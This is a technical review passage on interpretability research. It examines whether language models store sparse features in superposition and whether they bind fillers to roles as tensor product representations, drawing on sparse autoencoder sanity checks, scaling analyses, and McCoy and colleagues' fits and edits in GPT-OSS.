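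This differs from what Elhage and colleagues mean by computing in superposition. Their network approximated a nonlinear function, the absolute value, for 100 features with only 40 neurons. A vector symbolic architecture applies an operation that is linear in each input to everything in the sum. The nonlinear step comes afterwards, in a clean-up memory with a separate entry for every item. In the terms used here, this is computing with superposed storage. It also has superposition in the 2022 sense if the clean-up memory contains more vectors than the space has dimensions.

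### Dense vectors as compressed tables

The compressed schemes appear to discard most of the outer product. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, showed that under some conditions nothing is lost. Their argument begins with two sparse lists of feature strengths, **a** and **b**, each with *n* entries of which at most *k* are nonzero. Two dictionaries turn them into dense activation vectors with *m* entries, **x** = Φ**a** and **y** = Ψ**b**. Each of these has the form of the toy model's hidden layer, with more features than dimensions. Multiplying them entry by entry gives

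*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = (Σₗ Φᵢₗ*a*ₗ)(Σₖ Ψᵢₖ*b*ₖ) = Σₗ Σₖ (Φᵢₗ Ψᵢₖ)(*a*ₗ*b*ₖ)

The numbers *a*ₗ*b*ₖ are the entries of the outer product of **a** and **b**. The entry-by-entry product of the two dense vectors is a sum over pairs of features, weighted by these numbers. Each pair's direction is the entry-by-entry product of its two feature directions. If each list has 1,000 features and five are active in each, 25 of the million pairs are active. Binding two vectors in superposition entry by entry thus produces another vector in superposition, whose features are filler-role pairs.

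Recovering the outer product from the dense vector is then a compressed sensing problem. Frady and colleagues found that if some 2*k* + 1 columns of Φ are linearly dependent, multiplying each of them by the same column of Ψ gives 2*k* + 1 dependent columns in the dictionary of pairs. With a dependent set this small, we cannot recover every list with *k*² nonzero entries. In the example of the nine coloured shapes, the vectors for the three shapes sum to zero, so the vectors for the red circle, red square and red triangle do too.

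But not every list can occur. The difference between two outer products of the permitted kind has at most 2*k* nonzero entries in any one column of the table, while the dependence above involves 2*k* + 1 entries in a single column. The dependence therefore can't be such a difference, and this particular obstacle doesn't arise. The argument doesn't exclude other obstacles, and Frady and colleagues ran simulations with ten pairs of random dictionaries and 10,000 sparse vectors for each pair. In their example, about 40 dimensions were enough to recover a single list of features, but recovering the outer product took more than 140. A dictionary of pairs with fully random entries would have needed fewer, which again shows that the product rule requires extra dimensions. The simulations tested only a sample of vectors, so they support the equivalence but don't prove it for every case.

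The result extends to Plate's scheme, because a Fourier transform turns circular convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. The equivalence also depends on how one reads the vector. Optimisation recovers the whole list almost perfectly while the conditions hold, but fails abruptly when they don't. The usual dot-product readout is noisier, but it degrades gradually and can read one feature without the others.

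The algebra also shows why the sparse lists themselves are hard to bind without extra dimensions. If two lists of 1,000 units each have 20 active units at random, they share 0.4 active units on average, so multiplying them entry by entry usually gives a list of zeros. In 2015, Laiho and others proposed an operation that avoids this loss, but it works only for vectors divided into blocks with exactly one active unit each. It adds the positions of the two active units in each block, wrapping around at the end. In tests by Frady and colleagues, unbinding recovered more with this operation than with circular convolution over the whole vector or with their own method for sparse vectors without blocks.

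### A shared formula and separate claims

In each of these compressed schemes, a fixed linear map turns the large table into a shorter vector. Zhang and McCoy also use a linear map, but one that training can adjust freely:

**h** = *A* vec(Σₖ **f**ₖ ⊗ **r**ₖ) + **b**

where "vec" means writing the table as a list. For a given role, this amounts to multiplying the filler vector by a matrix specific to that role, because the outer product and *A* are both linear in the filler. The formula is then the same as *matrix binding*, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write as *A***x** + *B***y** for an ordered pair of vectors. If *A* and *B* are random rotations and the features have nearly orthogonal directions, their rotated copies are nearly orthogonal too, and ordinary dot products can read out either member of the pair.

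A dictionary-learning method applied to such vectors should find two directions for every concept, one for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo features". In their hypothetical example, a transformer layer adds a rotated copy of the previous word's vector to the current one. A probe trained on text ending in a harmless word could find toxicity only along the rotated direction. Even though the probe predicted toxic text well, subtracting that direction would remove the record of the previous word's toxicity and leave the current word's in place. They say it is an open question whether real networks behave this way.

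A freely adjustable linear map also weakens the claim that a network's vectors have tensor product structure. If the filler vectors and role vectors are each linearly independent, so are all their outer products, and a linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere. The model can then fit any assignment of directions to pairs, even one in which the directions for "cat as subject" and "cat as object" are unrelated. Zhang and McCoy's sentence experiments allowed this, since they used 77 nouns and five verbs, with at least 128 dimensions for the fillers and four for the three roles. A close fit to the training pairs therefore doesn't distinguish tensor products from a separate direction for every pair. The tensor product structure does restrict the model when there are many more fillers than filler dimensions, or when the model has to predict pairs missing from its training data.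 Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory test of the second kind, in which the approximation did generalise.

Evidence for either hypothesis therefore can't replace evidence for the other. Zhang and McCoy also model small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The simplest network has a 256-dimensional hidden state for 120 pairs of token and position, so the pairs could be arranged by filler and role without superposition. The toy model with 400 unrelated features in 30 dimensions has superposition, but its features have no fillers and roles apart from the one-entry fillers that any weighted sum allows.

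## Evidence for sparse features in trained transformers

Researchers choose the features of the toy networks, but they have to estimate those of a trained transformer from its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### Training a dictionary on activations

Researchers first run the transformer on a large amount of text and record the activation vector **x** of one layer at each token. They then train a separate network with one hidden layer to reproduce these vectors. Its hidden units, known as *latents*, usually far outnumber the dimensions of **x**. Latent *i* computes

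*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

and the reconstruction is a weighted sum with one direction **d**ᵢ for each latent:

**x**′ = **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖**x** − **x**′‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, which is Olshausen and Field's cost function with the penalty |*x*| and an activation vector in place of an image patch. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to Olshausen and Field's work. The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖ serves the same purpose as Olshausen and Field's adjustment of the elements' length.

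Sparse coding finds the coefficients through many rounds of inhibition, whereas an autoencoder computes every latent in one step. The autoencoder's weights **w**ᵢ can differ from its directions **d**ᵢ, which partly makes up for having only one step. In the earlier example with two pixels and three elements, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) gives the right activity for the first element on all four patches. But no single ReLU unit gives the right activity for the third, diagonal element at every strength, because it would have to output zero when only one pixel is lit, however bright, yet respond in proportion when both brighten together.

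The researcher also chooses the number of latents. An autoencoder with 73,728 latents trained on a layer with 2,304 dimensions has an overcomplete dictionary whatever the layer represents, so the dictionary's size is not itself evidence of superposition.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Klindt and colleagues list several early uses of sparse coding on language models, including a 2021 study of the transformer BERT by Yun and others, who judged the results by inspection. In May 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, were trying similar methods. They wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2023) that they had found factorisations that suggested simple hypotheses, but had nothing to persuade them that these were more than "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

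Later that year, Bricken and others at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. Some latents responded to easily identified kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, so the researchers could calculate how much more likely such text was when a latent was active. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a large model.

Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. They used the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three autoencoders:

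| Latents | Dead latents | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A latent counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

One latent in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check such descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each description matched the text that activated the latent, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They chose the latents in this test because they were easy to interpret, so the scores don't describe the dictionary as a whole. They also found that changing the activity of individual latents changed the model's output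 in ways that fitted the descriptions.

Most tellingly, many latents respond to a concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. A latent that merely detects particular tokens could not do this, so the result is good evidence that the model has learned directions for abstract concepts, which supports the claim that its representation is linear. It doesn't establish how many such directions the layer holds. Templeton and colleagues used a dictionary because they assumed the superposition hypothesis, and they acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the latents capture the model's computations.

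### Random networks and random directions

If interpretable latents were a sign of learned features, they should disappear when the transformer has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

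For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model described the text that activated the latent, then judged from the description alone whether highlighted tokens activated it. The scores for random transformers were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random transformers scored noticeably lower than trained ones, in line with the 2023 study, where such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

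Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where latents mostly detected one token or a few. This explains why the descriptions of the random models' latents scored well, since a description like "active on the word *bridge*" is easy to write and check.

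The random transformers are therefore a counterexample to the part of the superposition hypothesis that says superposition is learned in training, but perhaps not to the part that says a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They have a vector for each of some fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. If token identities count as features, a layer that carries these vectors forward does hold more features than dimensions, and the features that the autoencoder finds may be real. This superposition comes from the random weights, much as it comes from random nerve fibres in the 2010 proposal by Isely and colleagues.

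Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the transformer and randomised the autoencoder. They used a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 73,728 latents. In one baseline, the directions **d**ᵢ could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. With about 160 latents active, this baseline nearly matched normal autoencoders:

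| Measure | Normal | Directions held near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This baseline is less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the starting direction is **r**, then 0.8**r** + 0.6**u** satisfies the limit for any unit vector **u** orthogonal to **r**, so a latent could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature orthogonal to its starting direction.

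When Korznikov and colleagues also froze the directions completely, the gaps became larger. The variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. However, both kinds detected concepts equally well, scoring 0.70 at 225 active latents, where chance is 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The single-concept score is therefore weak evidence of whether training found the right directions, although the reconstruction and editing scores do reflect some learning.

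Researchers have also compared autoencoders with simpler tools, in particular linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 probing study by Kantamneni and others as part of the evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks. They also cite work by Wu and others and by Smith and others that found disappointing results in applications. These results count more against autoencoders as tools than against superposition, because a successful probe has found the concept along a direction, as the hypothesis predicts. But a probe can also read a concept that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues therefore put successful probes near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features, below the recovery of the directions themselves and well below experiments that change a feature and observe the behaviour.

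### Features with more than one dimension

Engels and others (2024) raised a different objection in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Heap and colleagues cite it for the now common view that a feature can be a subspace of a few dimensions, such as a plane, instead of a single direction.

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. A dictionary of seven directions, with one active at a time, reproduces all seven points. By the 2022 definition, seven features in two dimensions are in superposition. We could equally say that the plane holds one two-dimensional feature, the day of the week, in which case there is no superposition.

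Both descriptions give the same activation vectors, but how later layers use those vectors can distinguish them. If the model works out "three days after" by rotating the plane through three sevenths of a turn, the computation depends on the order of the days around the circle, which a list of seven separate features leaves out. The seven directions are also not nearly orthogonal. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.62, which would be serious interference between unrelated features but is useful similarity between consecutive days, much like the overlap in coarse coding.

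A network may break a continuous quantity into pieces. In the 2023 *Circuits Updates*, Olah and Batson described preliminary experiments with many features arranged around a circle, where each input activated all the features within a certain distance of a random angle. They reported signs that the network divided the circle into discrete parts, though they suspected that the finest division was a failure of training. They also pointed to image networks that use about ten neurons for the orientation of a curve, although two could represent it with the sine and cosine of the angle. If the network makes such a division, a dictionary with one latent for each part describes it correctly. If it doesn't, the dictionary divides the circle as finely as its size allows, with ten latents 36 degrees apart or a hundred 3.6 degrees apart, and neither spacing reflects a division in the network.

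### Loss and width

Other evidence doesn't depend on autoencoders. If a language model stores more features than it has dimensions, interference between them should contribute to its errors, and should be smaller in a wider model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out how the loss should fall with the width *m*.

They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through the training procedure. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss was the total frequency of those it left out. If the *i*th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1). With strong superposition, the network represented all the features with overlapping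 vectors. The loss then fell roughly as 1/*m* for many frequency distributions, because the squared overlap between evenly spread vectors in *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*. It fell faster than this only when the frequencies dropped off steeply, with α above about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and studied the matrix that converts the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. This matrix has one vector per token, and the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a* and found *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred *a* = 0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures on loss and size. Token frequencies have an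 α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts hardly any improvement with width under weak superposition, so the results clearly favour strong superposition.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than the exponent. For *n* vectors of length one in *m* dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)), which is very close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. Random vectors also average 1/*m*. With more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, any reasonably even spread gives the observed trend. The designer also fixed the number of tokens, so training's contribution was to give even rare tokens substantial vectors.

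The exponent could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues mention theories in which the loss falls as 1/*m* without superposition, for instance when the dataset is fixed and the model grows, though they think these apply to models that are large relative to their data. The larger models they compared are also deeper, and depth contributes to the loss in a way they did not model. Training language models that differ only in width, or only in how much superposition the training allows, would separate these influences. Even then, the result would cover only the vectors for output tokens, and abstract features in the middle layers could behave differently.

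### From a good fit to superposition

A sparse dictionary can fit data that have no sparse structure. For example, suppose a dictionary has 360 directions, one degree apart, and the data are a round cloud of random points in a plane. Every point lies within half a degree of some direction, so one active element reproduces it with a squared error below 0.01% of its squared length, even though the cloud does not contain 360 features. A dictionary can't cover thousands of dimensions this densely, but the fits to real models are also much looser, and frozen random directions explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's activations.

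The dictionary can also be wrong when the data really are in superposition. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of the three matched only 3 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, it recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, mostly the most frequent features. This is a severe test, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions typically disturb each readout by about 0.44 of the signal, compared with 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.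 But the results show that explained variance does not measure whether the features are right.

Several observations would distinguish sparse features in superposition from a dense code that a sparse dictionary merely approximates:

| Observation | Sparse features in superposition | Dense code |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries of increasing size | one size gives the most economical description | no size stands out |
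| Repeated training | the same directions, if training succeeds | different directions that fit about equally well |
| Random data with the same mean and variance | much harder to code sparsely | about as easy to code sparsely |
| Activating several features together | errors that match the overlaps between directions | no such pattern |

Bricken, Olah and others proposed the first test in 2023. They measured the total information needed to write down both the dictionary and the codes, since a larger dictionary takes more information but allows sparser codes. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the total was lowest when the dictionary had the true number of features. They thought finding such a minimum in real activations would be significant evidence for real features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the autoencoders' loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the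 computation used to train them. This could happen either because the code is dense or because the layer has more features than any of their dictionaries.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives evidence against sparse features, because the features found change when training is repeated. This doesn't refute sparse features, since Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem covers only dictionaries that fit perfectly, and the results on artificial data depend heavily on the type of autoencoder.

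In small-scale experiments, Heap and colleagues found that artificial data in superposition were much easier to code sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The advantage was smaller for GloVe word vectors. Passing Gaussian noise through a small untrained network also made it easier to code sparsely, so a trained transformer layer should be compared with an untrained network as well as with noise.

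Agreement between models may also be evidence of sparse features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed that two networks with identical features get low scores on the usual similarity measures if they store those features along unrelated directions. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the scores are only about 0.09. In pretrained vision and language models, the latents of sparse autoencoders agreed better across models than the raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition, as they say, but latents that respond to simple properties of the same input would also agree, so untrained networks would again be a useful control.

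Counting interpretable autoencoder latents can overstate the number of features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder and Korznikov and colleagues 200, so even if extrapolating from such samples gives more interpretable latents than dimensions, there may not be more features than dimensions. Measuring how well a linear readout recovers each feature is also not enough. For uncorrelated features, the shares of variance that linear readouts recover add up to at most the number of dimensions, so with ten times as many features as dimensions, the average share is at most 10%. A rare feature can still be easy to detect at that level. If it is active once in a thousand tokens, always at the same strength, its signal is about ten times the typical interference, and a threshold separates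 the two. A test for superposition therefore has to measure how well features can be detected with a threshold.

The last row of the table comes closest to the mechanism. Suppose the directions for two features overlap by 0.2, and later layers treat the second feature as present when its readout exceeds 1.5. Adding the first feature at a strength of 10 raises the second readout by 2, so the model should behave as if the second feature were present. At a strength of 5 the readout rises by only 1, so the model should not. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations is not fitted to that threshold. Correctly predicting the strength at which this mistake appears, for many pairs of features, would meet the highest of Shi and colleagues' six levels, which requires an account to predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

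## Evidence for roles, fillers and binding in trained transformers

Even a correct list of the features active in a layer would not show which ones belong together, a problem Elhage and colleagues set aside in their toy models. Trained transformers do keep track of such pairings. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, turn active sentences into passive ones, and it succeeded 94% of the time. The sentences often contained several nouns and adjectives, so a model that recorded only which words were present could not have determined, for example, whether the politician or the gardener was polite.

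### Four ways to record a pairing

One option is *pair features*, with a separate direction for each pair, such as "red triangle" or "blue triangle". Superposition allows many directions, but the network has to learn each one from examples. Wattenberg and Viégas see possible evidence of pair features in the dictionary that Bricken and others trained on a one-layer transformer. It had separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, rather than a single latent for English prepositions. An autoencoder may miss rare pairs. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each occur often enough to get a latent even if "inspiring architecture" does not.

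A transformer can also bind attributes to objects by using its separate vector for each token. In "a red triangle and a blue square", an attention head can copy "red" into the vector at "triangle" and "blue" into the vector at "square". This works until a single vector has to describe the whole scene.

Connecting separate tokens with *tags* takes fewer resources. The network adds the same arbitrary vector **p** to "red" and "triangle", and another vector **q** to "blue" and "square". To find the triangle's colour, a later layer looks for the colour word with the matching tag. The network can reuse a few tags for any number of different items, but adding the tokens together loses the pairing, because the total is red + triangle + blue + square + 2**p** + 2**q** whichever colour had which tag.

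A transformer could produce vectors that pair roles with fillers, as tensor products do, without ever computing an outer product, which it has no obvious way to do. An attention head multiplies another token's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current one. This is nearly the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, which has the same form as a tensor product followed by a linear map. The comparison is inexact, as they point out, because transformers include nonlinear steps, each head's matrix has low rank, and the matrices of different heads need not be nearly orthogonal.

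### Tags, pointers and distances

The best-known evidence for tags comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who studied in 2023 how language models bind entities in context. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe the result, there is a low-rank matrix *A* that extracts a tag from each token's vector **t**, and the model treats two tokens as bound if

*A***t**ᵢ ≈ *A***t**ⱼ

Suppose "triangle" has the tag (1, 0), "red" has (0.9, 0.1) and "blue" has (0.1, 0.9). The dot product with the triangle's tag is 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "blue", so the model should answer that the triangle is red. If we swapped the tags of the two colours and changed nothing else, it should answer that the triangle is blue.

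Feng and Steinhardt found that nearby tags are more likely to match, but they reported no other structure in the tags. The same entity could therefore have a different, effectively random tag in every text. Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that linear probes and dictionary learning might find nothing in these tags, because both methods look for directions that mean the same thing in every text. If they are right, a complete list of sparse features could still lack the information about how those features are bound together.

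A *pointer* is similar to a tag but gives the location of the other token. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2024 study by Prakash and others, who found attention heads that seem to move positional information so that the model can connect an entity to a description of its state elsewhere in the text.

Relations can also be stored in the differences between token vectors. Hewitt and Manning found in 2019 that, after a fixed linear map, the squared distance between two words' vectors in BERT approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. For "cats chase dogs", we could place "chase" at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The squared distance is 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, which matches the tree. Chi and others later suggested that the direction of the difference encodes the type of relation, such as an adjective modifying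 a noun. A sparse autoencoder normally receives one token's vector at a time and would miss relations stored this way, so Wattenberg and Viégas propose training autoencoders on differences between tokens.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

Wattenberg and Viégas reviewed the evidence for tensor products and related schemes in 2024 and found it mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had largely negative results, but a 2019 paper by McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky had found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks. That paper introduced a fitting method called DISCOVER and applied it to recurrent networks and to models that produce sentence vectors. In 2020, Soulos and others used the same method to change a recurrent network's output by editing its representations.

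Two papers from August 2026 extend the work to transformers. Zhang and McCoy gave the claim that trained networks use tensor products a name, the *Tensor Product Representation hypothesis*, and McCoy and colleagues tested it on a wider range of networks. Both papers use essentially the same procedure:

1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are. For a list of letters, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their positions.
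2. They fit the formula **h** = *A* vec(Σₖ **f**ₖ ⊗ **r**ₖ) + **b** to the network's activation vectors by minimising the squared error, while the network itself stays fixed.
3. They replace the network's vector with the fitted one and let the rest of the network produce its output. The score is the share of unseen inputs for which the whole output is correct.

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They used four designs, including ordinary transformers and a *bottleneck transformer*, which must pass the whole list through a single vector. Without the bottleneck, each vector probably needs to hold only one letter, so a good fit would be weak evidence of binding.

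Of the five sets of roles compared, the best one identifies each letter by its distance from both ends of the list, which gives 21 roles. With these roles, the average score was 0.973 for the bottleneck transformer trained to reverse lists and above 0.99 in all the other cases. Giving every letter the same role worked badly because it discards the order, but it worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

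Although there are 729 roles based on each letter's two neighbours, they always did worse than position roles, so a good score doesn't come simply from having more parameters to adjust. If a network counted only from the left, roles that count from both ends would fit just as well, because fitting could give the same vector to all roles at the same distance from the left. The method can therefore confirm that a set of roles works without showing that the network distinguishes all of them.

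### From toy networks to language models

A language model produces a vector for each token at each layer, so researchers have to decide where to look for a representation of a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, because a model that reads from left to right has not seen the whole sentence before then. They analysed seven open models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. For each, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. These decoders exactly reproduced every sentence of the type "The spy helped the poet", and usually more than 85% of short lists of nouns and more than 50% of complex sentences.

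The decoder worked perfectly on the simple sentences when given fitted vectors instead, with subject, verb and object as the roles. On complex sentences, position roles worked better than grammatical ones, so the representation at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order.

The decoder did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones, even though it had been trained on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.96 with fitted vectors and 0.71 with real ones. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents symbolic structure imperfectly and that the fit removes the noise. The result shows that the decoder relies mainly on the part of each vector that the formula captures. But the remainder may not be noise, because the full stop's vector may also carry information that doesn't help reconstruct the sentence. In Zhang and McCoy's own fits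 to full stops, the formula explained only 64% to 74% of the variance in three language models, compared with at least 90% for models designed to produce sentence vectors.

These tests show only what a new decoder can extract. To test what the language model uses, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS for every input token at all 25 layers, except for the fixed wording of each prompt, and let the model answer. The six tasks were arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. The analysis covers only one model because it took just over 3,000 GPU-hours.

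The best roles let each token's vector encode that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" encodes "spy" with the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". With these roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Roles that let a vector encode only its own token did worse, so the token vectors in GPT-OSS do not work purely as separate registers. The best set of roles was also the largest in five of the six tasks, but McCoy and colleagues report evidence that its size does not explain its success.

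### Changing who did what

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, we can change one pair without disturbing the others. Suppose a network that reverses lists is given W, X, C. Subtracting the fitted vector for "C in third place" and adding the one for "D in third place" should make it output D, X, W. McCoy and colleagues found that such edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks, and that in the full-stop experiments the edited vectors worked nearly as well as the unedited ones.

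In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 0.903. Some changed a filler and others changed a role:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which variable a program passes to a function | 0.96 |
| Move a letter from one variable's list to another's | 0.950 |
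| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Moving an adjective poses the same problem as the coloured shapes. The words stay the same, but "polite" now describes the economists instead of the tourists, and the model's answer changes to match. The program edits likewise change which list belongs to which variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied the mechanisms behind this kind of binding for variables in programs, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026) studied them for entities mentioned in a text. McCoy and colleagues looked instead at how the model represents the result of the binding.

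Editing only the vectors of the tokens to be changed worked almost as well for replacing a filler but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, while the word's place in the structure is spread across the vectors of other tokens.

The role edits cannot have worked by altering a built-in position code, because GPT-OSS adds no position vectors to its residual stream and uses position only when attention compares tokens. In a further test on passive and present-tense sentences, edits based on grammatical structure worked, while those based only on word order mostly failed.

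These edits don't rule out tags. The method relies on roles that mean the same thing in every input, so it could not track tags assigned at random in each text. But if a model always gave one tag to the first entity mentioned and another to the second, those tags would look just like roles. The task formats are so regular that the two possibilities are hard to tell apart.

### What a good fit shows

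Because the linear map *A* is freely adjustable, a close fit might reflect pair features instead of tensor products. It still rules out a great deal. For the letter lists, 26 letters and 21 roles make 546 pairs, while there are about 321 million possible lists. The formula has to describe all of them as sums of 546 vectors plus a constant, and a nonlinear network has no obligation to cooperate. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vectors must satisfy

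**h**(QMZ) − **h**(QS) + **h**(VS) = **h**(VMZ)

This equation expresses additivity, meaning that each pair contributes the same vector whatever else is in the list. It holds for pair features as well as for tensor products. The edits to GPT-OSS, which subtract one pair's vector and add another's, would also work with either.

It also applies to much of Zhang and McCoy's argument that the hypothesis unifies several methods for interpreting networks. They derived four methods from the formula and built working versions of them from a single fit. Analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen" follow because the shared pairs cancel. *Activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another, follows because the two inputs differ in one pair. When they predicted that difference from the formula instead of running the model a second time, the patching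 effects correlated above 0.999 with those from the usual method in three language models. The prediction is impressive, but a table with one vector for each noun in the subject role would make it equally well. The sparse autoencoder has one feature for each pair, so it doesn't need the product structure either.

The linear probes do depend on it because one set of filler vectors serves every role. To build a probe, Zhang and McCoy invert *A* and unbind a role, as they do for the autoencoder. For the sentence models, most of the constructed probes scored close to the trained ones. The worst case was the subject in ModernBERT, where the constructed probe scored 90% and the trained one 99%.

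*A* is hard to invert. In Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, *A* compresses a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries into 256 numbers, so it has no exact inverse. They also tried a case where the sizes match, with a table of 20 × 20 entries and a network of 400 units. The inverse of *A* then recovered the table from the fitted vectors but not from the network's real ones, although the two sets of vectors were closely correlated. They found that *A* shrinks many directions almost to zero. Undoing a shrinkage by a factor of 1,000 turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 10, so they had to use a modified inverse that limits this magnification.

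A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the network's own vectors allow the clean one-step readout that Smolensky designed. For example, one type of recurrent network trained to reverse lists produced the whole list correctly 99.96% of the time when given fitted vectors, but a linear probe trained on its own vectors identified the first item only 59% of the time. The formula adds pair vectors, drawn from 120 possible pairs, in 256 dimensions. If it described the network exactly and the pair vectors were linearly independent, a linear probe would make no mistakes. So either some of the pair vectors nearly coincide, or the 7% of the variance that the formula misses is large enough to hide them. The network's decoder can still recover the item because it is nonlinear and produces the list over several steps.

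The best evidence that a fit captures more than pair features comes from held-out pairs. McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without any example of certain pairs, such as C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained them. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the fit would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. At best, its predictions would put the right letters in the gaps in a random order. With *n* missing pairs, that order is right with probability 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/6 for three. A code that only added letter vectors to position vectors would do no better, because the sum doesn't record which letter is in which position. So beating this baseline requires binding.

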